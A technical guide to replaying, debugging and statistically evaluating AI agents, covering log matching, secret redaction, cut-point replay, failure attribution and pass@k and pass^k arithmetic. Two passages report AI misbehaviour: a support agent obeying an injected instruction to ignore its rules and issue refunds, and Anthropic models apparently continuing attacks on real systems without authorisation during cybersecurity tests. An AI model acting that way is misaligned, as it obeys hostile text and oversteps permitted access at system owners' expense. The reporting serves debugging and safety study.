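Random IDs are the usual reason for normalising. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) explains that OpenAI attaches a new random ID to every tool call, so Docker's tool standardises those IDs before matching. Speedscale, which makes software for replaying network traffic, demonstrates the problem using an app that puts a new ID in the URL and a timestamp in the body of each request. But normalising too much is dangerous, because a rule that replaces every number with a placeholder would turn refunds of $50 and $500 into the same request.

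Exact keys differ in which fields they include, and a change to a field the key omits won't prevent a match. Bernstein's key includes the model, provider, prompt, temperature and output limit, so a response logged at temperature 0.7 won't match a request at temperature 0. Nakajima's description of ActiveGraph's key lists tool definitions and the output schema but doesn't list temperature.

Changing the key can make old logs useless. Bernstein originally used only the model and prompt in its key, and when its developers added the other settings, every older log stopped matching. If a log stores complete requests, the software can compute new keys from them and keep using the log.

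### When no entry matches

An agent may make a tool call that isn't in the recording, so every replay needs a rule for unmatched calls. The main choices are to stop the run, make the call for real, or return an error to the agent.

Stopping is the safest default, and Bernstein and NovaFabric both use it, but it hides everything that would have happened afterwards. In Liu and Lu's study, 25 replays stopped because a login token's expiry time was different. When they let the remaining logged code run, 24 of the 25 ended with the same database changes and test results as the original. Counting each stop as a failed replay would have greatly overestimated the problem. But Liu and Lu ran logged code, and a live model might have reacted to the changed text.

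Falling back to a live call lets the run continue but mixes recorded data with current data. The agent might read Monday's balance from the log and Friday's exchange rate from a real service, then reach a conclusion that was not true on either day. The run still finishes normally, so nothing reveals the mistake unless the harness logs each live call.

Replaying tool calls against live services can also do real damage. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it* warns that its replay tool does this by default, so a replayed payment call "refunds the card again". NovaFabric classifies tools by their effects and requires a separate permission for each class, so an operator can allow live reads without allowing live payments. It has no way to determine an MCP tool's effects, so it classifies all MCP tools as "unknown".

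Returning an error avoids both the interruption and the side effects, but the agent can't tell that the error came from the replay. A good agent may work around it and finish the task by a different route, which tests its error handling instead of the behaviour you wanted to repeat. A weaker one may give up, and the test will count a gap in the log as the agent's failure. An empty result would be even worse, because the agent could take it as evidence that no record exists.

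It is sensible for most teams to stop the replay by default when a request has no match in the log, and to record that request in full. ZenML lets users choose a policy for each replay, including a prepared answer for a particular call. A prepared answer works when the call is harmless and you know what it would return. If unmatched calls keep appearing, the agent is no longer following the logged run, and a frozen environment works better.

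### What agrepl's perfect score means

Mudasiru's agrepl is one of the simplest replay tools to use. A developer puts `agrepl record --` in front of the command that starts the agent, then replays the run with `agrepl run`. It needs no changes to the harness and works with any programming language, because it intercepts network traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet.

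During recording, the proxy forwards each request and saves the response. During a replay, agrepl runs the original command again, blocks all outgoing traffic and answers each request from the log. When it compares runs, agrepl separates meaningful differences in the HTTP headers from noise.

Mudasiru tested agrepl on five workloads with 250 replays in total and reported a perfect fidelity score of 1.0. The median time per step fell by 98.3%, which would reduce a two-second model call to 34 milliseconds.

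This is good evidence that the mechanism works on programs like those five, but the 250 replays are much weaker evidence than 250 different agents would be. If replay is deterministic, later replays of a workload will match whenever the first one did, so most of the repetitions add little. The agrepl project page, *Debug AI agents with deterministic replay*, advertises "100% reproducibility", but five workloads are too few to support that claim.

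The score also doesn't measure whether the model would give the same answer again. agrepl's own description of replay is "a lookup, not a re-execution", and replay reads the model's answers from the log just as it reads a saved web page.

A network proxy also can't record anything that never crosses the network. When a coding agent lists a folder or runs a test suite locally, the command runs again during the replay, on whatever files are there now. If somebody has edited one of them, the result changes, so the next prompt changes, and the proxy has no matching entry for the model call. The clock and random numbers can cause the same problem. Replaying a coding agent therefore requires a frozen container as well as a log of its network traffic.

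A log can't support some of the uses suggested for it. The agrepl project page says developers can "tweak prompts" and test them again from the log, and Docker suggests trying 100 versions of an agent's configuration against a single recording. Replaying a log can test changes to the code that handles a response, but a new prompt is a new request, and the log contains no response to it. If the matching is loose enough to return the old response anyway, the test shows how the model responded to the old prompt.

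Most model traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can read it only if the agent's machine trusts a certificate that the proxy controls. Anyone who stole the certificate's private key could read other encrypted traffic from that machine. NovaFabric's design permanently rules out this kind of interception. Instead, it attaches to the model and web libraries inside the program, which is safer but requires support for each library.

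### Keeping secrets out of the log

A complete log contains every prompt, file and tool result the agent handled, so it can include passwords, API keys and customers' personal data. The obvious credentials are easy to remove. Docker's tool, for example, deletes the two request headers that normally carry API keys, and Docker says this makes its logs safe to commit to version control.

That is true only if no secret appears anywhere else. If a coding agent prints a configuration file containing a database password, the password ends up in the tool result and every later prompt. NovaFabric scans the whole log for patterns that look like secrets, replaces them and scans again. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists what the scanner can still miss, including passwords, login tokens, some private keys, database connection strings and personal data in general.

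Redaction can also break the replay. Suppose a login returns a token and the agent sends it with the next request. If the log replaced the token with `[REDACTED]`, the agent will receive and send that placeholder during replay, so the replay software has to apply the same replacement to the recorded and replayed requests before comparing them.

Each secret should also keep the same placeholder wherever it appears, and different secrets should get different placeholders, such as `TOKEN_1` and `TOKEN_2`. A single placeholder for both tokens would erase the difference that decided whether Liu and Lu's logout cancelled the first token. A hash of the whole response can't replace a redacted copy, because software can't recover the response from it. NovaFabric keeps only hashes of some tool results at its lower recording levels, so it can't replay those calls.

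No scanner catches every secret, so it's best to keep real ones away from the agent. A frozen environment can use made-up customers and test accounts whose passwords don't work elsewhere. Logs from real customers need restricted access, a deletion date, and a check before anyone shares them. agrepl stores its logs locally, but its `share` command makes a run available to teammates on other machines, including everything in its prompts.

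## Reproducing and fixing a failed run

*Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses an illustrative incident to show how to use a log to turn a failure into a test. A customer asks a broker's agent to sell about $1,000 of Acme stock, which trades at $190 a share. The agent should sell five shares, but the planning model copies 1000 into the order's quantity field, and the tool sells 1,000 shares for $190,000. The broker's server returns a success code in 30 milliseconds, and nothing raises an alert because the order was valid.

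### Why a successful rerun proves little

Most developers would start by sending the same request again, which may not reproduce an intermittent failure. Suppose the planner confuses dollars with shares once in 20 requests. A live rerun will succeed 95% of the time, and ten reruns will all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10), without any fix. A developer who changed the prompt before those ten reruns could easily and wrongly conclude that the change had worked.

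In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several models with different roles work on one task. All the runs used temperature 0. A live rerun failed in the same way 68% of the time, but only 6.9% of the tasks succeeded within three reruns, so most reruns that avoided the original failure must have failed in a different way. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of those 162 reruns failed.

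Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the fault is gone. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the original run failed because the agents couldn't extract the weather data. In a rerun, the agents still didn't have the data. They gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns.

Replaying the steps before the failure from the log and running only the rest live reproduced the original failure 81% of the time. This beat a full rerun by about 26 percentage points when the log supplied at least nine steps, and by 10 points when it supplied two or three.

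### What full replay shows

Full replay is deterministic because the log supplies the result at every boundary. The stock agent has three boundaries: the planner, the `place_order` tool and a second model call that writes the reply to the customer. Chawla and Koul's logging tool, Chronicle, labels them `agent[1]`, `place_order[1]` and `agent[2]`.

The developer can work backwards from the sale. `place_order` received a quantity of 1000, and the planner's output already contained that number. So the tool worked correctly, and the mistake came from the planner.

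Full replay can also test a fix to the code between boundaries, such as a parser that turned a correct quantity of 5 into 1000. But it can't show how often the planner confuses dollars with shares, because it returns the same planner output every time.

Suppose the developer now adds a guard to `place_order` that blocks any order above a set value. A natural test is to replay the incident and require that the tool block the order. The result depends on whether the tool runs:

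| Version of `place_order` | All three answers from the log | Planner from the log, tool live |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | Fails | Fails |
| Guard added | Fails | Passes |
| Guard added, plus a harmless rewording | Fails | Passes |

In the middle column, the harness returns the logged result, "1,000 shares sold", without running `place_order`, so the test gives the same result whether or not the new code fixes the bug.

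### Cut-point replay

The last column is an example of cut-point replay, the main operation in *Chronicle*. The developer chooses which boundaries run live with new code, and the log answers the rest:

```
replay("stock_sale", live = [place_order[1], agent[2]])

agent[1]         from the log     sell 1,000 shares of Acme
place_order[1]   live, new code   order blocked
agent[2]         live             reply to the customer

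assert place_order[1].status == "blocked"
```

The test replays the planner's bad order from the log every time, so it passes only if the new code stops the order. The second model call runs live because its logged reply followed a completed sale, and that reply no longer fits once the order is stopped. A developer who only wants to test the guard can use the logged reply there too and avoid running a model.

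It's important to run the test on the old code as well, to check that it fails. But the old `place_order` will try to sell 1,000 shares again, so the test needs a simulated broker.

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents: the stock sale, a refund that used the order number as the amount, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. Full replay gave identical results 20 times in a row without calling a model. The cut-point tests failed on the unguarded code and passed on the repaired code for all six incidents. They also passed after 30 harmless rewordings. The baseline, which took every answer from the log, failed all the repaired versions.

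Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per step, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. In a separate test with a small model on a laptop, calls took about three seconds, and their duration varied too much to detect any slowdown from recording.

Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together, so six correct verdicts mainly confirm that the mechanism works. Their mutation study is more informative. They made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing `>` with `≥`, and counted how many changed a test's verdict:

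| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Cut-point test caught the change | 51 |
| Change affected only output that the test ignores, and the tool still blocked the action | 31 |
| No test built from these recordings could catch the change | 110 |

The baseline caught none of them. Among the 82 mutants that changed what the tool did with the recorded input, the cut-point tests caught 62%, and none of the mutants they missed allowed the unsafe action.

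The 110 uncatchable mutants are uncatchable because each log contains only one input. Suppose the guard's limit is $10,000. Replacing `>` with `≥` changes the result only for an order of exactly $10,000, and the logged order is for $190,000. For the same reason, a guard that blocked every order would pass the test. A team should add an ordinary order that must go through and a few orders close to the limit.

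The study's biggest limitation is that it used simulated functions instead of models. The 20 identical replays are evidence that the replay code is deterministic, but they don't show that Chronicle can reproduce a failure from a real hosted model. The agents also had only three steps, with no loops, retries or choices between several agents, which make real failures hard to reproduce. Chronicle can't yet record parallel tool calls or replay a logged exception, so it couldn't reproduce an incident that began with a time-out. It also doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if the number of calls to each boundary stays the same.

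The guard doesn't correct the planner's mistake either. With a limit of $10,000, a planner that made the same mistake with a $5 stock would sell $5,000 of shares instead of $1,000, and the order would go through. A more thorough fix would make the mistake rarer, perhaps by stating in the tool's description that quantity means a number of shares. Testing that fix requires running the planner live more than once.

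### Finding the step that caused the failure

In a three-step run, a developer can find the mistake by reading the log. In longer runs the mistake is harder to find, and models don't reliably find it. On a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best method in AG2's *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* identified the step where the mistake occurred only 14.2% of the time.

Uncertain labels are part of the problem. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 cases from that benchmark and found the labelled step uncertain in 14, often because the agents had tried several plans and each had failed differently.

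An experiment can test a suspected step directly. The developer restores the state before step k, changes one thing, continues many times and compares the failure rate with that of unedited continuations:

```
for version in [original, edited]:
    for i in 1..20:
        state = restore(log, before_step = k)
        apply(version, state)
        result = continue_live(state, seed = new_seed())
        record(version, failed(result))
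```

If the model server uses seeds, each continuation needs a new one.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool for such experiments. It can force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch models from step k onwards. It can also leave everything unchanged and let the same model choose again at step k. If this lowers the failure rate, the agent could still have avoided the failure at that point.

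Choosing again at step k means that all the later steps happen again too, so an irrelevant early step can look important. Shah's example is a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. Suppose the agent obeys 30% of the time:

| Step at which the model chooses again | Continuations that fail |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% |
| Decide to refund | 30% |
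| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup didn't cause the refund, but going back to it gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically clear effect. In this run, that step is the decision to refund, one step before the refund itself.

This rule doesn't work well when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose an agent sends a wrong payment only if it misreads the amount and then skips a check, and each mistake happens 30% of the time when the model chooses again:

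| Original mistakes kept | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Only the misreading | 30% |
| Only the skipped check | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Going back to the misreading lowers the failure rate by 91 points, since the agent then makes both choices again. Going back to the check lowers it by 70. These effects add up to 161 points, although the two mistakes together raised the failure rate by only 91.

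The tool can divide the 91-point increase in failure rate using Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Adding the misreading first raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, or 21 points. Adding it second raises the rate from 30% to 100%, or 70 points. The misreading's share is the average of the two, 45.5 points, and the skipped check's share is the same.

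Shah tested the method on a simulated run with this structure and an irrelevant third step. The tool estimated the steps' contributions as 0.44, 0.45 and approximately 0, for a total of 0.909, compared with the exact total of 0.91. The other test was a three-step simulation with one decisive step, which the tool found. These results support the statistics, but they don't show how well the method identifies causes in real incidents.

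### Checking the restored state

Shah's tool reports a match rate, which is how often the replayed model takes the logged action. It does not guarantee exact replay, and for hosted models such a guarantee would often be false. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* points out that Shah's paper gives no actual match rate.

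The same critique also tested snapshots that leave out the random number generator's state, using an environment with randomly failing tools and no model. Restored copies of each of the 24 states still matched one another, but they diverged from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving the generator's state removed every difference.

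A developer should therefore compare a restored state with the original run as well as with other copies. An experiment on failure rates is still valid if the random draws differ, as long as both versions draw from the same distribution, but not if the restored state is missing a file or message that would change what the agent is likely to do.

### Did the edit work, or was the agent lucky?

DoVer, a system by Ma and colleagues, automates the search for a repair. A model reads a failed run, guesses where the error occurred, and rewrites a plan or an instruction at that point. The agents then continue from the saved state three times. These continuations succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on web and research tasks, and 49% of the time on GSMPlus, a set of school mathematics problems.

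On the web and research tasks, between 29% and 67% of the guesses remained inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the new instruction. In one case, the instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDFs, and DoVer could then solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

Ma and colleagues don't report how often the agents succeed from the same point without an edit. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, made that comparison by repairing local errors in failed runs. Three of their seven settings are especially relevant:

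| System and tasks | Success without repair | Success with repair | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | 7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| MathChat, exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | 41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| Magentic-One, research tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | 4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |

DoVer's 49% also came from MathChat on GSMPlus, so much of that success may have been luck, though the two studies probably used different models. DoVer's other tests used Magentic-One, where unedited continuations rarely succeeded, so luck is a weaker explanation for the 18% to 28%. The results on the exam questions show that a repair can have a large effect of its own.

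*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adjusts the score of a proposed fix for luck. It replaces one action in a failed run and continues the run five times, then repeats the agent's original action at the same step and continues five more times as a placebo. In one case, an agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and send an email, but the email was missing or incomplete. Several models proposed a new email at step 43, after which all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of the five placebos. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of the five placebos. The refund change may well have made things worse, but without the placebo it would only have looked useless.

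A successful edit doesn't prove that the failure began at that step. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, Canale and Soulis would count a repair at either step. A developer who wants to prevent the next failure still has to work out why the agent skipped the policy.

### Likely failure or fluke

The developer of the stock agent can now test the new tool description. Suppose they restore the state just before the planner's call and run 20 continuations with each description. The agent orders the wrong quantity in 14 continuations with the old description and 3 with the new one.

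The failure rates are 0.70 and 0.15, so the difference is 0.55. Its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.13

and the 95% interval is 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or about 30 to 80 percentage points. This formula is rough for small samples. A more reliable one, which combines a Wilson interval for each failure rate, gives 25 to 73 points. Both intervals are well above zero, so the new description almost certainly helps.

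Five continuations of each version would not have been enough. If one version failed four times out of five and the other failed once, the Wilson-based interval for the difference in failure rates would run from about 0 to 83 percentage points, even though the result would look just as convincing.

The original incident was also not a fluke, since the agent made the mistake in 14 of the first 20 continuations, which used the old description. With the new description, it still made the mistake in 3 of 20, so the guard has to stay. If only 1 of the first 20 continuations had failed, the developer would have needed many more runs to tell whether the new description helped, and the guard would have been the more urgent fix.

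Debugging therefore needs both exact replay and variation. Exact replay gives all 40 continuations the same conversation, prices and account balance, so the tool description is the only deliberate difference between the two groups. Letting the continuations vary after the replay ends shows how likely the failure was, which the developer can't learn by replaying the same 1,000-share order.

Anthropic used this approach in September 2026 to study incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. One internal model stopped its attack after concluding that the systems were real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the log, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped by chance.

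Anthropic also edited the evidence available to two other models. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

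## Scoring an agent whose runs differ

Rerunning one step 20 times shows how likely one failure was. To compare whole agents, teams run a benchmark and report the share of tasks each agent completes. Most published scores come from a single run of each task, and running the same benchmark again usually gives a different score.

### How far a single score can move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with unit tests that check each solution. They tested three models in two harnesses, with two temperatures for each pair, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, which produced the 60,000 trajectories mentioned earlier. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding) and Mistral's larger Devstral 2. One harness, nano-agent, is a minimal program they wrote. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and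 DeepSWE's developers used it to train the model.

These are five of the combinations, at the temperatures recommended for each model:

| Model and harness | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% | 26.4% |
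| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 32.2% | 37.0% |

Across all 12 combinations, the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE and Devstral 2 are practically tied, but researchers who ran each once could have reported DeepSWE ahead by 4.8 points or Devstral 2 ahead by 5.4.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread. For every pair of model and harness, the standard deviation was at least as large as at the recommended temperature, and Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Greedy decoding delayed the first difference between runs, for example from a median of token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE on nano-agent. But runs still diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory, so the difference had almost the whole run to grow. The two greedy Paginator runs described earlier are an example.

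The spread could be larger in commercial products that summarise old context, because the summaries add variation. Neither harness does this, and Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect to future work.

An average over 500 tasks also hides how much results can vary on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office workflows in real business software, restoring the same starting state before each run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one HR task three times and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 10% every time. None of these nine runs finished its task, so pass-or-fail scoring would mark them all as failures.

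Shi and colleagues argue that the environment can't explain the variation because they reset it each time. The model's sampling probably explains most of it, but restoring a database doesn't control page-loading times or random numbers that the software draws later, as AppWorld's login tokens showed.

### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs also show how much an agent would gain from retries and how often it succeeds every time. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose you ran a task m times and c runs succeeded. The estimates for that task are:

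```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is 0 if b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Take a task that the agent solved in 6 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Four of those choices contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 0.967. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.167.

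| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.967 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.024 |

Calculating pass^3 as 0.6³, or 0.216, is simpler but gives estimates that are too high on average. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.5, so pass^2 should be 0.25, and you run the task twice. You'll see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate in each case gives 0, 0.25 or 1, which averages 0.375. The formula with combinations gives 0, 0 or 1, which averages 0.25.

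Ten runs with only four failures give a pass@5 of 1.000, because any five of those runs include at least one success. Five new attempts could still all fail, which would happen about 1% of the time for an agent with a true success rate of 0.6.

For DeepSWE on R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, pass^5 was 15.5%, pass@1 was 34.4% and pass@5 was 52.9%. The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks on which five attempts give mixed results, here 37%. For Devstral 2 on nano-agent, the three figures were 49.1%, 63.5% and 76.2%, so 27% of tasks gave mixed results. (The study's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst cases, but that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.)

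You can't calculate pass@5 or pass^5 from pass@1 alone. If DeepSWE had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are nearly impossible.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose you run two agents n times each on the same benchmark and compare their average scores. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

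By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get a significant result in 80% of experiments, the true difference δ must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. So δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' study was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent (2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, rounded up). Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Detecting 1 point would take 8 runs at the smallest standard deviation they observed, 0.7 points, and 51 at the largest, 1.8 points.

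By the same formula, comparing one run of each agent can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Two identical agents would differ by 2 points or more in about a third of such comparisons, and a real 2-point improvement would be statistically significant only about 16% of the time. Many papers claim improvements of that size from single runs. Devstral 2, however, scored 63.5% on nano-agent and 34.9% on R2E-Gym, a difference large enough that one run with each would have shown that the harness mattered.

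The formula assumes that scores roughly follow a normal distribution and that you already know σ. Bjarnason and colleagues tested for normality, and 11 of the 12 combinations passed, although ten runs are too few to reveal a modest departure from it. The study's table lists one run as enough to detect a 10-point difference, but this is true only if someone has already measured σ for a similar agent, because you can't estimate it from a single score.

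Detecting small differences takes a lot of compute. Thirty-six runs of 500 tasks is 18,000 attempts per agent. The 40,000 attempts run on the study's own machines took about 3,500 GPU-hours. At that rate, 18,000 attempts would take roughly 1,600 GPU-hours.

### Error from the choice of tasks

That calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it can only tell you which agent is better on those tasks. If you want to know how the agents would do on other software bugs, you also have to account for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of error:

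variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task. V measures how much the probability of success differs between tasks, and W measures how much the result varies between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs per task reduces only the W term.

The scores for DeepSWE on R2E-Gym give a rough estimate of V and W. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks means W is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.113. For pass-or-fail results, V and W add up to 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, so V is also about 0.113. The standard error is then 2.1 points with one run per task and 1.6 with ten. More runs per task cannot reduce it below 1.5.

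Comparing the agents task by task removes some of this error, because a task that is hard for both lowers both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that such paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller. The table shows the smallest difference that an experiment with 500 tasks would detect 80% of the time. It uses Miller's formula and his assumption that the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks:

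| Runs per task | On the same 500 tasks | On new tasks, very similar agents | On new tasks, less similar agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 points | 7.4 points | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 points | 3.6 points |

The last two columns use correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 between the agents' success probabilities. Repeated runs help more when the agents are similar, as two versions of one harness usually are. But even unlimited runs couldn't show that a 1-point lead on these tasks would carry over to new ones.

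Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example that requires 969 to detect a 3-point difference. Miller miscalculates the paired variance in that example as 1/9. The assumed variance of 1/12 for each agent and correlation of 0.5 give a paired variance of 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough.

If you have only one run of each agent, you can use McNemar's test for a quick paired comparison. It uses only the tasks on which the agents got different results. Suppose that on a 500-task benchmark, agent A solves 40 tasks that B fails, and B solves 25 that A fails, so A leads by 3 percentage points. The test statistic is (|40 − 25| − 1)² / (40 + 25), or 3.0, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance.

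A common mistake is to count every run as independent evidence. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, and it scored 77.3%. The first error formula in their paper treats all 3,200 answers as independent, which would give a margin of ±1.5 points. Their results table correctly bases the margin on the 50 questions, which gives about ±8.5 points.

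Related tasks cause a similar problem. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. The same can happen on a coding benchmark that takes many tasks from one project.

With a limited budget, adding tasks is usually better than adding runs. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that spreading 400 attempts over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%. Their example assumes more variation between tasks than they found in any of their tests, but the reduction is still 65% if the variance between tasks equals the variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs are the better choice once you've used every task in the benchmark.

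### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues also propose reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) alongside accuracy. In Miller's notation, it is V / (V + W), the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. The ICC is 1 for an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, and 0 for an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both agents have a pass@1 of 50%, but retries help only the second. For DeepSWE on R2E-Gym, the estimates above give an ICC of about 0.5.

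They measured the ICC with 64 runs per question on FRAMES and on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Both models in this table had web search, and the last column follows from the ICC and V:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.094 |
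| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.174 | 0.063 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.088 | 0.089 |

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a higher ICC as more consistent behaviour, and conclude that GPT-5 was both more accurate and more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions. But the last column shows that GPT-5's results varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's between runs of the same question, because GPT-4o almost always failed. GPT-5's ICC was higher only because it succeeded much more often on some questions than on others.

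GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o on FRAMES, but that explains only part of its lower ICC. Even if W had stayed at GPT-4o's level, the ICC would have dropped to 0.58, because the questions differed less in difficulty for GPT-5. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time has an ICC of 0, even though most customers would call it reliable. Reporting W or pass^k is therefore more informative, and the ICC is mainly useful for deciding whether a benchmark needs more tasks or more runs.

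The ICC also takes many runs to estimate. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.428 with 2 runs per question, 0.341 with 8 and 0.313 with 32. On easier questions, it settled after 8 to 16 runs.

### Why fixing one seed doesn't help

With a deterministic server and a frozen environment, fixing the seed lets anyone reproduce an agent's score exactly, but that score is still one draw from the range the agent could have got. DeepSWE's ten runs on nano-agent scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. With a fixed seed, all ten would have given the same score from that range, and their standard deviation of zero wouldn't measure how much the score depends on luck.

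Fixing the seed can make results less trustworthy if someone tries several seeds and reports only the best. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten seeds will score about 2.3 points above the average. Running ten seeds chosen in advance avoids this, makes the experiment repeatable, and still measures the spread.

Greedy decoding measures an agent that behaves differently from the one customers use. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives an example with true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if it got it right 60% of the time at temperature 1, and always gets it wrong if it got it right only 40% of the time.

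If those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding keeps the average score at 50% but triples V from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single sampled answer, so greedy decoding is no more precise than one sampled run, and extra runs can no longer reduce the error. If they are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, greedy decoding also raises the average score from 67% to 75%. Temperature can change real agents' scores too, as the next section shows.

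For questions with one-token answers, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the correct token as the score, which removes run-to-run error without changing the temperature. An agent's result depends on thousands of tokens and many tool results, so it has no single probability to use as the score, and repeated runs are the only general option.

### Sharing seeds between two agents

Engineers who compare two simulated systems often give both the same random numbers, so that luck affects both equally. If the results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would cut the number of runs needed from 36 to 18.

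This works only while each random number has the same role in both systems. Suppose one agent's prompt has an extra instruction, so it writes "Let me search" where the other writes "Let me check". The two agents now have different text and different probabilities for every later token. The 200th random number might choose a file name for one agent and a comma for the other, so a draw that helps one is no more likely to help the other. Since runs usually diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory, shared seeds synchronise very little of it.

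Sharing seeds between the two agents does no harm, but it's safer to plan the number of runs as if it had no effect. Giving them the same tasks and starting snapshots is much more useful. If the change affects only a late step, both agents can also start from the same replayed history, as in the previous section's test of the tool description.

### Behaviours too rare for a benchmark

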